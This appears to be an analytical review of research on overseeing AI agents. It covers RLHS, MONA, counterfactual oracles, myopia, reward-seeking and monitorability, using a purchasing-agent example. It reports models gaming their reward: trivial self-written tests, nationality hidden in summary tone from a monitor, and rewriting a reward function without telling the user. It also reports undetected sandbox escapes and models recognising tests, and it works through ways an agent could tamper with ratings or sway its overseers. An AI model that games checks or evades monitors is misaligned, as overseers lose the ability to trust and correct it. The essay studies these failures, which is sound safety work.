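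Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. Nobody was rating these answers, so the models were applying habits they already had. An agent under counterfactual oversight would need similar knowledge of its overseer to predict the overseer's ratings, and could use that knowledge to work out what the overseer would like to hear.

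### Raters who don't notice a swapped choice

Predicted approval is also only as stable as the opinions it predicts. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted a psychology experiment in which researchers secretly swap what a person has chosen. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. For half of the pairs, they then had to justify their choice on a page that showed only the answer they had picked, except in four cases, where it showed the rejected answer and described it as their choice.

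Participants pointed out the swap in 9 percent of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 never did. One of them had picked an answer that explained why people associate Lucifer with the planet Venus. The participant was then shown the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

The swap came after the choice, so the experiment doesn't show that the original choices were careless or that a persuasive answer would have changed them. Some people may also have noticed the swap and said nothing, since 40 percent showed some awareness of the manipulation. But the result is a warning against judging a review's quality by the reviewer's explanation, since a manager could write a sensible defense of a rating they never gave. Rater inconsistency can also change the overall verdict. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters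 in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority judgment of harm flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts.

Unstable ratings don't necessarily favor flattery, because random errors weaken the signal without pushing it toward agreement. Wu trained reward models on data after reversing some of the choices at random. Reversing between one-sixth and one-third of the choices, depending on the model, halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers. The reversals did far more damage when Wu concentrated them on the closest comparisons, which are probably also where a persuasive memo can most easily change a rating.

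AI judges had a different weakness. Nine of the 15 that Wu tested almost always objected when someone calmly told them, wrongly, that they had chosen the other answer. But when someone correctly named their choice and insisted the other answer was much better, the median judge gave in 91.4 percent of the time.

### When the users do the rating

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it was too sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI's earlier statement,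 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

Before the release, a small group of users tried the model and liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users. The testers had spent a lot of time with the model and knew how it was supposed to behave, so they were closer than the users to the overseers Christiano had in mind. But their complaints were partly about tone and style, and none of the testers explicitly reported sycophancy. The case suggests that ratings from live users reward flattery more than OpenAI's main signal did. How much more is unclear, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no figures for the effect of each.

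Participants in two experiments rated sycophantic answers about 9 percent higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports both experiments, one with hypothetical situations and one with live conversations.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had about 400 people discuss policy questions or get feedback on emails from one of four versions of the same model. One version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, two were instructed to flatter to different degrees, and one was left unmodified. When a simulated user pressed the models to accept wrong answers, accuracy was 82 percent for the accurate version, 60 percent for the unmodified one and 9 percent for the most flattering one. Yet participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others.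 They rated the flattering versions no higher than the unmodified one, which was already fairly sycophantic. Training on such ratings would discourage bluntness, but might do little to make a model flatter more than it already does.

### What better reviews might change

Outsiders' ratings can reward flattery even when the model's answers are its only contact with the raters. The clearest evidence is that crowd-workers sometimes preferred a well-written falsehood, which supports the view that persuasion survives in the review. But raters who have a minute and no way to check facts are much like the hurried manager without the delivery log. We can infer much less from this evidence about an overseer who has hours, full records and a steady supply of random cases from real use.

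A small experiment suggests that a model can learn to try to satisfy a better evaluator than those it was trained with. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a model to say whether a user had solved an addition problem correctly. The model earned 1 point for pointing out a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for accepting one, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was supposed to be. They gave the model a label describing the evaluator. In the test, the label described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, a kind that had never appeared in training. The model accepted 21.6 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 47.9 percent for a model trained without labels.

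Results varied widely around the average, and three of the nine training runs failed to overcome the original model's sycophancy. The labels were accurate because Harris and colleagues had set the evaluator's suggestibility themselves. A company that wanted to label its own reviews this way would first have to find out how easily a slanted memo sways each of its reviewers.

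## Whether to judge before or after the consequences are known

Time and records help a reviewer, but they don't show how an order will turn out. The manager could wait to see the outcome before judging, but researchers disagree about whether that would be better. Some argue that raters should see the results first, because people who rate an action immediately reward overly optimistic promises. Others argue that an agent rewarded for results may pursue results that fool the rater, so raters should judge an action by what they expect it to lead to. Researchers have developed a training method and run experiments in support of each view.

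### Why promises win immediate ratings

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) for judging advice after its results are known. Advice is often only as good as the decisions people make with it, so someone who rates it immediately has to guess how those decisions will turn out, just after listening to the assistant. An assistant trained on such ratings can therefore get higher ratings by making people too optimistic.

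Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways to value the advice. Let *U* be what the eventual outcome is worth to the person, given what they decide to do. Then

foresight value = the average of *U* under the person's own beliefs after the conversation

hindsight value = the average of *U* under a separate world model's beliefs

The world model simulates what happens next. If developers leave the conversation out of its prompt, its predictions don't depend on anything the assistant said.

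Suppose the purchasing agent must choose between flimsy desks and solid ones. Desks that last are worth 1 to the company, and desks that fall apart are worth −1. The flimsy desks have a 30 percent chance of lasting and the solid ones 90 percent, but a rosy memo convinces the manager that the flimsy desks have a 95 percent chance. The flimsy desks then have a foresight value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, compared with 0.80 for the solid desks with an honest memo. The hindsight value of the flimsy desks is 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40, and the solid desks stay at 0.80. The rosy memo therefore earns a higher rating than the honest one if the manager rates immediately, but a lower one if ratings are based on accurate simulated outcomes.

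The memo can still change which desks the manager buys, but not how the simulated desks hold up. Liang and colleagues conclude that the assistant has no incentive to distort the outcomes, even if the world model is inaccurate. That is true of distortion through the assistant's wording, but the assistant can still exploit errors it didn't cause. If the world model relies on the maker's brochure and gives the flimsy desks a 95 percent chance of lasting, their simulated value is 0.90, and an assistant that has learned this will recommend them.

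Liang and colleagues also calculate how far ahead the simulation has to run. If each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, and the reward for one step can vary by at most *R*, then stopping after *N* steps changes the difference in value between two courses of action by at most

γ^(*N*+1) × *R* / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and *R* = 1, the largest possible difference is 10. The error from stopping is at most about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. The formula doesn't cover mistakes within the simulated steps.

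### The simulated shop

In the main experiment, a chatbot advised simulated customers who each needed one particular feature and often also wanted the lowest price. The shop sold ten kinds of product, with three models on offer at a time and eight listed features for each model. The chatbot could see the listings, some of which left a feature unspecified, but customers had to ask it about the features.

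A purchase without the required feature scored −1 and buying nothing scored 0. For a suitable purchase, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable model divided by the price paid. The researchers call this score true utility.

A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customers and simulated the outcomes. It also compared pairs of conversations, which gave 10,000 training examples for each task. Some chatbots trained on comparisons made right after the conversation, which is ordinary RLHF with a simulated rater. Others trained on comparisons made after the customer found out whether the purchase met the requirement. Liang and colleagues call the second method partial hindsight because the customer learns nothing about the products they didn't buy.

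Training on immediate ratings made the chatbots more popular but less useful. One based on Llama 2 7B ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71, which is worse than if its customers had bought nothing. With partial hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18. True utility was still 0.12 when the chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes less accurately.

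In one conversation, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended a $1,010 set and said it had 8K, though the listing didn't specify the resolution. The one trained with hindsight recommended a $1,438 set that had 8K. The same pattern appeared in restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses.

The effect on general sycophancy was small. Liang and colleagues tested shop-trained versions of Llama 3 8B on a TrustLLM benchmark task that measures how much a model's answers shift when the user's stated preferences change. The original model scored 0.685, the RLHF version 0.700 and the hindsight version 0.667, where lower is better. Average accuracy on the benchmark's tests for made-up facts improved more, from 0.44 to 0.50 with hindsight. This may be because false claims about products lowered the chatbot's ratings in the shop,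 while nothing there directly tested whether it would change its answers to suit a customer's opinions.

### What 200 shoppers thought before and after

The researchers then recruited 200 people online for ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings and ten used one trained on partial hindsight. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

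| Measure | RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---:|---:|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot trained with hindsight. Immediate ratings of the RLHF chatbot did not correlate significantly with true utility, so people couldn't tell from the conversation whether it had served them well.

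The study is good evidence about the finished chatbots, but its participants didn't supply the ratings used to train them. In a separate check, the simulated customer's preferences matched the majority view of 30 people in each of ten scenarios, though ten is not many. Hindsight is also unusually easy in the shop, because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't, while it may take years to find out whether a desk was a good purchase.

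Liang and colleagues also report a failure of partial hindsight. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model met the requirement. The customer bought it and found that it did have adjustable racks, but didn't learn that the cheaper model had them too. True utility was 770/950, or 0.81. A customer who could see the facts about every model would have noticed the error. The researchers also trained chatbots with that much hindsight, but real purchases rarely provide it.

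### Approval from a far-sighted overseer

Farquhar and colleagues take the opposite approach in MONA, whose full name is myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Since the agent is myopic, any concern for the future has to come from an overseer, who estimates how useful the action will be later:

reward for an action = immediate reward + the overseer's estimate of its later usefulness

The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. Suppose an action is useful to the agent only because it sets up a trick two steps later. An overseer who doesn't foresee the trick has no reason to approve of the setup, and the agent gets no credit when the trick succeeds. So the overseer can prevent the trick without being able to detect it.

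Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. They allow the agent to explain its action before the overseer approves it, but note that explanations make it easier to win undeserved approval in a single step, which MONA doesn't prevent.

The experiments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings designed to contain a multi-step trick. In the two settings with language models, both methods used the same rewards. The difference was that ordinary training also gave earlier actions credit for later rewards.

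In the first setting, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were valid and correct, but not that they covered the problem. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model typically wrote one trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already sorted, and wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model simply called Python's sorting function. Over ten training runs for each method, the MONA models earned less training reward, but their code did better on hidden tests.

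In the second setting, the model summarized a loan application and then used only that summary to decide whether to grant the loan. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while income and expenses predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

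Ordinary training raised the model's score above 0.4, although its penalties from the monitor stayed below 0.002 out of 1. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. When two applications were identical except that one applicant was Welsh and the other English, the model described the Welsh applicant's debt as very low relative to income but warned that the same figures left the English applicant very little disposable income. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application made no difference to its performance.

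The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a 4×4 grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent can score twice by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated rates from the data released with the original experiment. Ordinary training produced this trick 91.5 percent of the time and the intended behavior 7.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.0 and 99.9 percent with MONA. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA from an agent that always used the trick, and the agent unlearned it.

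These experiments show that removing credit for later rewards can prevent tricks that need several steps. They don't test whether an agent could persuade its overseer to approve a bad action, because the overseer was a language model with narrow instructions or, in the grid, a calculation from a known good strategy. MONA also didn't remove every trick from the programming task. The model sometimes used a one-step trick, writing code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer.

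### How results can corrupt the approval

Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of the loan task in which approval depended on results. A frozen model, which no longer learned, read each summary and made a loan decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. This removed any incentive for the agent to cooperate with its own later decisions. But the agent still learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to decide by nationality. This worked even though nobody had trained the frozen model to take part, because its decisions were predictable and the agent got credit for them.

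Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank ways to construct approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer approves an action if it would help them finish the task in their own way.
2. The overseer estimates how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what it does next.
3. The overseer asks a better predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes.
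4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator, or in the real world, and bases approval on the result.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer bases approval on the result.
6. The agent finishes the task in the real world, and the overseer bases approval on the final reward. This is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning.

They expect the second option will often be the right one, and used it in their main experiments. The first is safer, but it limits the agent to plans the overseer could carry out alone. Under the third, a more accurate forecast isn't always safer. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, without telling the overseer why. The overseer would then approve the summary and reward the trick.

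Only a few points on this ranking have experimental support, and the safer options have drawbacks. A MONA agent misses brilliant moves whose purpose its overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which top players took for a blunder. A MONA agent can still improve on its overseer. If approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each action, the agent provably does at least as well as that expert. In 2025 the researchers didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because they thought people could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

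An overseer with poor foresight is also tempted to judge actions by their results. In Camera Dropbox, researchers added random errors to the approval. The agent then had to plan more steps ahead to perform well, and planning further ahead made it more likely to block the camera.

Heath replaced the exact approval in Camera Dropbox with estimates from trained classifiers, which are closer to what a real overseer could provide. The best version showed no camera-blocking, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time, mainly because it usually failed at the task. This is little evidence about whether learned approval is safe, since an agent that rarely achieves anything is also unlikely to manage to block the camera. The run used 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. One of the classifiers had also learned to predict camera-blocking, which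 gave the overseer help that MONA is supposed not to need.

### Evidence against exposure

Farquhar and colleagues respond directly to RLHS, describing hindsight as a remedy for sycophancy, which takes one step, but warning that it encourages tricks that take several. The two sets of experiments are compatible because neither tests the danger that the other addresses. In the shop, the chatbot takes no further action after the customer decides, so it can't tamper with the result. In the loan task, the overseer doesn't rely on the agent's promises.

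RLHS is closest to the fourth option in the ranking, because a simulated person acts on the advice and a simulator supplies the result. Farquhar and colleagues warn that under this option an agent may nudge the person into unknowingly completing a trick. The dishwasher conversation looks like a mild example, because the chatbot hid the cheaper model, the customer bought the expensive one, and the result looked fine.

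With real outcomes, the main difficulty is that waiting gives the manager evidence but also gives the agent's action time to change the manager or the evidence. Suppose the manager rates the desks after a year, going by complaints. If every failure leads to a complaint, the flimsy desks average −0.40 and the solid ones 0.80, as before. If a share *c* of the failures never reaches the manager, who then assumes the desks are fine, the averages become

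flimsy: −0.4 + 1.4*c*

solid: 0.8 + 0.2*c*

Losing some evidence at random does limited harm. With half the complaints missing, the solid desks still rate higher, 0.9 to 0.3. But delayed ratings, unlike immediate ones, give the agent a reason to make complaints disappear, whichever desks it buys. If it also runs the complaints inbox and plans ahead, it can raise *c* to 1, and then both orders get a perfect rating.

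A myopic agent gets no credit for emptying the inbox later, but it can still benefit from others' errors. Suppose a help-desk program closes complaints about wobbling and passes on complaints about broken legs. If the flimsy desks fail by wobbling and the solid ones by breaking, the flimsy desks score 1 on average and the solid ones 0.8. The agent learns to buy desks whose failures the program doesn't pass on, much as the loan agent learned to write summaries that influenced the frozen model.

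The table shows which kinds of influence a single action can still have. Doctored evidence counts as prior influence because it changes what the manager believes before giving a rating.

| What the overseer sees | Prior influence | Rating tampering | Persuasion in the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the proposed action | Closed if the rating comes before the action | Closed if the rating comes before the action | Open, and checked only by what the overseer already knows |
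| The action and simulated outcomes | Mostly closed if the rating follows quickly | Mostly closed if the real action hasn't happened yet | Narrower: false promises fail, but omissions can succeed |
| The action and real outcomes | Open for as long as the overseer waits | Open for as long as the overseer waits | Narrowest for claims that the results can contradict |

Simulation also lets the agent choose actions that the simulator overrates. Under any of these arrangements, a far-sighted agent could use earlier actions to influence the overseer, which is why MONA needs myopic training as well as the overseer's foresight. Decoupled approval would address some of the prior influence and tampering, but it generally can't be combined with real outcomes.

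In counterfactual oversight, the overseer can judge an action before or after its consequences are known. Christiano's original version allows late feedback, so the agent predicts a rating that could reflect a year of the action's effects. His later training procedure relies on foresight alone. Making reviews rarer doesn't change any row of the table.

Between seeing no consequences and waiting a year for them, the overseer can judge an action by its immediate result. In the online discussion of MONA, Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the paper, recommended letting the overseer of a computer-using agent see the state immediately after each action. If the agent opens a restaurant's menu instead of its booking page, the overseer can see the mistake at once. An action can do much less to affect the overseer or the records in a few seconds than in a year, although a message that persuades instantly would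 still manipulate the overseer.

The manager could also use the results of old orders to judge new proposals. If last year's desks have already received their final rating, a myopic agent gains nothing by hiding their defects now. The manager would have evidence about desks, and no order's rating would depend on its own results. Neither Liang and colleagues nor Farquhar and colleagues tested this arrangement. It works only if the manager understands why the old orders did well. A manager who has noticed only that wobbly desks draw few complaints will approve more wobbly desks in advance.

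## Whether training produces an agent that behaves as the argument assumes

A proof that the purchasing agent gains nothing by influencing its manager applies to the training objective, the quantity that training pushes up or down, and not to the motives of the trained model. Training adjusts a model until it scores well on the cases it meets, and different motives can lead to the same scores. One agent might order good chairs because the manager would approve of them. Another might order them because good orders are the easiest way to get high numbers into the ratings spreadsheet while nobody can edit it. The two agents place the same orders until someone gives them access to the spreadsheet.

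*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from a computer game. Developers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

### Dai's three features and four remaining problems

In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai restated the hidden Oracle as a machine learning method with three features:

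1. Supervised training. A person writes a label without seeing the system's answer, and a program measures the distance between the two.
2. Online learning. The system never stops learning, so it can eventually adjust when the cases it meets change.
3. Random selection. Developers pick the training cases after the system has answered, so it can't behave differently on them.

Dai warned that a system might perform very badly, possibly in a malign way, while it is still adjusting. If the company starts buying laboratory equipment, for example, the agent will place its first orders before any review can correct it.

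Dai also listed four problems that the three features don't solve, and thought it wrong or misleading to call the two designs in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* safe. The system may expect the operators of a simulation to change its training signal, or a hostile group in the real world to take control of it. If it can't predict a person exactly, its approximation may resemble a human-like agent with non-human values. The last problem, which Dai called inner alignment, is that training may not produce a model that tries to minimize its error on the present case alone, conditional on that case being selected for training. An agent whose manager reviewed every order could also have these problems, since none of them comes from making reviews rare.

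### Whether the agent would attack the grading program

Turner objected to Dai that the program measuring the distance is a physical system, which the Oracle's behavior can affect, so making it hard to hack is much like building a stronger box around a system that is looking for ways to hurt its makers. Dai asked whether the risk wouldn't at least be much smaller if the answer sat in a memory buffer until a simple program compared it with the label. Christiano instead replied that gradient descent, the usual training method, won't optimize for hacking the program.

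A small calculation shows why. Suppose the system estimates that a desk should cost *o* = $250 and the manager's label is *y* = $200. With squared error,

loss = (*o* − *y*)²

slope of the loss as *o* changes = 2(*o* − *y*) = 100

Training lowers the loss by moving the answer down toward $200. The slope is calculated with the label *y* held fixed, so an answer gets no credit for any power it has to change the label. But if the system somehow raised the label to $250, the loss and the slope would both be zero, and training would leave the system unchanged. Christiano accepted that an Oracle that hacks its way to zero loss stops learning, but wrote that the same is true of one that interferes with its training in any other way.

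The calculation applies to labels, and an agent that learns from ratings has less protection. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior came before a high recorded rating, even if that behavior was editing the record. Decoupling prevents this only when the conditions of its proof hold.

Dai then tried to work out which model training would have to produce. His first answer was a model that minimizes the actual distance between its answer and the label, regardless of what number the program computes. He soon noticed that such a model could still reduce the distance by changing the label. He concluded that developers want a model that minimizes the distance as if it had no influence on the label, even if it has some.

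| What the model tries to minimize | If it could alter the program | If it could alter the label |
|---|---|---|
| The number the program computes | Alters it | Alters it |
| The actual distance to the label | Leaves it alone | Alters it |
| The distance to the label, ignoring its own influence | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone |

The purchasing agent could pursue the recorded rating, the manager's actual rating, or the rating the manager would give without its interference. Rating tampering helps with the first, and prior influence helps with the first two. In any training case where an agent can do neither, all three motives lead to the same answers and therefore the same loss. Dai called an agent with the third motive "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and wondered whether it was feasible to train one.

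Rubi and Johannes, who studied Oracles in a research training program, call the third kind of model "consequence-blind". They think such a model is unlikely to arise by default, and that nobody yet knows how to train one reliably. Asking a model about a world where nobody reads its answer doesn't guarantee that it is consequence-blind. A person who is asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman knows that the question is about fiction, but may still pick the answer that will impress their friends. An Oracle could likewise choose its answer to a hypothetical question for its effect on real readers. Rubi and Johannes would prefer a model that doesn't know it can affect the world, but developers would have to keep it from working this out from facts as ordinary as "machines can make predictions".

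Turner's worry is realistic for at least some language models, since a few that Denison and colleagues trained occasionally rewrote their own reward function. In one case that Anthropic published, the model didn't tell the user about the change. However, those models learned from rewards, not from labels written by an overseer who hadn't seen their answers.

Physical barriers may also become less dependable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI models are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, describes a test in which researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2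 made succeeded without alerting a monitor that watched its actions, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of runs, which the 45 percent figure excludes, and AISI used a pre-release version without its safeguards. The test therefore measures what the model can do when asked, and provides little evidence about whether it would attack a grading program unprompted.

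### Whether the agent cares about later reviews

A far-sighted agent may accept a lower rating today to make tomorrow's reviews easier. In the discussion of Dai's post, the commenter Ofer described a learning rule that looks only at the present case and still produces such agents. The rule scrambles all of a model's parameters when it fails a case and otherwise leaves them alone. A model that succeeds nine times in ten has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of getting through 100 cases unchanged, while one that succeeds 999 times in 1,000 has a 90 percent chance. After a long time, the surviving model will probably be one that also does well in later cases, perhaps because it makes them easier.

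Dai replied that gradient descent doesn't work this way, because the update from a single case should move the model away from any parameters that worsen the present loss to improve later ones. For example, the slanted news digest loses half a point in its own review, so each review of a slanted digest makes slanting rarer, regardless of how it affects the next day's order. Ofer agreed, but thought the worry might still apply to evolutionary algorithms, which keep the best-performing models and discard the rest.

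Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, distinguished two ways to end up with a far-sighted model. In one, the training procedure itself rewards performance across cases, which can happen without anyone noticing. If the company runs ten versions of the purchasing agent for six months and keeps the one with the best average rating, that choice favors whichever version made the manager easiest to please, even if every update was myopic.

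In the other, nothing rewards far-sightedness, but training finds a far-sighted model anyway because such models are simpler or more natural. Dai doubted this. He argued that a far-sighted model probably has some parameter for how far ahead it looks, and that gradient descent would keep lowering it until the model looked no further than the present case. Hubinger answered that reinforcement learning has no separate discount for rewards in later episodes, only one for later rewards within an episode. He thought that an agent whose actions in one episode can influence the next would naturally keep applying the same discount across the boundary between them, since that boundary exists only in the training procedure.

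Dai pointed out that his Oracle gives a single answer per episode, so it has no later steps to discount. This is a good reply for simple predictors and for an agent that gets a separate rating for every order. It is weaker for an agent that learned to plan ahead before it began to receive separate ratings. Dai granted that inner alignment could fail in so many ways that researchers should probably try to solve it in general instead of blocking each failure individually.

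His argument about the slope also requires that looking ahead lead to lower ratings in the cases under review. If the manager can't tell a slanted digest from a useful one and rates both 7, the reviews create no training pressure to remove the slant. Rubi and Johannes mention a similar hybrid, an Oracle that considers how a prediction would affect its later ones only when choosing between equally good predictions, though they consider it unlikely. They find it at least plausible that many training procedures produce myopic Oracles by default, but they don't know how to make this more likely.

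Dai also asked how to tell whether a learning algorithm optimizes one episode at a time. Christiano knew of no mechanical test. He said that most common algorithms are known to converge, at least roughly, to optimizing the reward within each episode, and that for other algorithms one should ask whether the algorithm makes a model with the suspicious property more likely to survive. None of the participants ran an experiment. The convergence results are mathematical and describe where training leads in the long run, so they don't establish how a particular model will act in a situation it hasn't met.

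### What models trained on graded tasks follow

Højmark and colleagues measured a related motive, which they call reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and adjusts its behavior to fit those beliefs. The grader can be a reward model in training, the scorer in a test or a monitor in use. In one example, a model from late in training answered 4 when asked for a random odd number, in a prompt that also contained a stray block of data suggesting that a grader rewarded even numbers.

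To measure this tendency, the researchers gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs. They trained one on invented articles and textbooks implying that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, while another authority, such as the model's developer, prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's texts implied the reverse. If the first copy then writes comprehensions more often than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over the other authority's, and the difference between the two rates measures how strongly it does so.

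The researchers applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. The difference in the grader's favor tended to grow during reinforcement learning, while preferences between the other authorities stayed close to zero. The late version's honesty also depended much more on its beliefs about the grader than an earlier version's did. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it couldn't finish the task without it. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finished work.

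The method also gave sensible results on models whose inclinations the researchers already knew. The average difference was 86 points for a model that others had trained to exploit flaws in its grading, compared with 33 for the unmodified original.

This matters for counterfactual oversight because its agent has to pay attention to ratings. A reward-seeker follows whatever process assigns the reward, so it follows the manager's judgment, as the manager wants, only until someone else controls the ratings or the agent finds a way to change them. Højmark and colleagues did not test whether their models cared about later rewards, and their definition covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that uses it to protect another goal. So there is now experimental evidence that training can strengthen a motive to satisfy the grader, but it doesn't settle the dispute between Hubinger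 and Dai.

### When the agent expects hostile reviewers

An agent with exactly the intended motive can still go wrong if it predicts that somebody else will do the reviewing. Suppose a dishonest supplier's accomplices might take over the company's review system. The manager would rate an order from this supplier 3 and a better order 7, but the accomplices would rate them 10 and 0. If *h* is the chance that the rating comes from the accomplices, the predicted ratings are

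dishonest supplier: 3 × (1 − *h*) + 10 × *h* = 3 + 7*h*

better order: 7 × (1 − *h*) + 0 × *h* = 7 − 7*h*

The agent buys from the dishonest supplier once *h* exceeds 2/7, or about 29 percent. If reviews are rare, *h* can pass that threshold even when the agent thinks a takeover is unlikely. Suppose the agent puts the chance of a takeover at 1 percent, and the manager reviews one order in 100, while the accomplices would review every order. The chance of a review by the accomplices is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, and by the manager 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. If someone reviews the order, it is about as likely to be the accomplices as the manager, so *h* is roughly one half and the dishonest supplier wins by 6.5 to 3.5.

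Christiano's coin avoids this trap when the agent predicts the rating that would follow if the coin came up heads. A takeover doesn't make heads more likely, so *h* stays at 1 percent. But *h* still rises if reviews come late, since a year's delay gives the accomplices a year to act. A fixed scale from 0 to 10 also helps, because without one the accomplices could offer a rating so high that even a tiny chance of it would determine the agent's choice.

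Dai's worry about simulations has the same structure, with the simulation's operators in place of the accomplices. The agent might come to believe that the operators will change its training signal at some particular moment, and every past review would be consistent with that belief. Ofer suggested a variant in which an Oracle that cares only about its present score gives answers that lead people to run many copies of it under conditions where a perfect score is nearly certain. It would do this to make it more likely that it is one of those copies. Christiano replied that training would penalize such answers if they appeared in training cases.

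These failures are hypothetical so far. If the agent wrongly expects a takeover, real reviews would eventually contradict that expectation, but the agent may have placed many bad orders by then.

### Several agents with separate coins

Hiding one system's answer is not enough if other systems' answers remain visible. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual Oracle about semiconductor prices. Each Oracle predicts on the assumption that nobody will see its own answer but people will see the other's.

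Suppose a company will earn 6 if nobody reads a forecast of its profit, and otherwise 4.2 plus 60 percent of the forecast. Two investment firms forecast the profit with separate Oracles, and when one firm hides its Oracle's answer, investors read the other's. If the second Oracle publishes a forecast of 6 while the first Oracle's answer is hidden, the profit is 7.8, and the first Oracle learns to forecast 7.8. When the second firm hides its answer, investors read the forecast of 7.8 and the profit is 8.88. The next step gives 9.53, and the forecasts keep rising toward 10.5, the self-confirming forecast that hiding the answers was meant to prevent.

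If each Oracle's answer is hidden when its own coin comes up heads, 1 time in 100, both answers are hidden in only 1 case in 10,000. When one Oracle's answer is hidden, the other's is still visible 99 times in 100. Including the 1 time in 100 when the other is hidden too lowers the final forecast only from 10.5 to about 10.4. The two firms could solve the problem by sharing one coin that hides both answers together, but the rivals would have to agree to this, and a third firm could undo it by publishing its own forecast.

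Even a single Oracle can leak in this way if people who don't get an answer rephrase the question and ask again, which is much like asking a second Oracle.

A similar problem could arise for the manager. Suppose ten assistants each send the manager memos and digests, and the company withholds one assistant's digest for review while the manager still receives the other nine. If those nine tend to praise long warranties, the manager may come to value warranties more and rate the tenth assistant accordingly. No assistant has an incentive to persuade the manager through its own digest, but each learns from the ratings of a manager whom the others have influenced. This is also an argument rather than an experimental result, and the two-firm example is a calculation. The original experiment with 26 companies involved only one Oracle, so it did not test for this problem.

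### Models that recognize tests

Recent models often suspect they are being tested. According to 凤凰网, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 percent of runs of one AISI pre-release test, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, that some properties that support monitoring are weakening faster than they expected.

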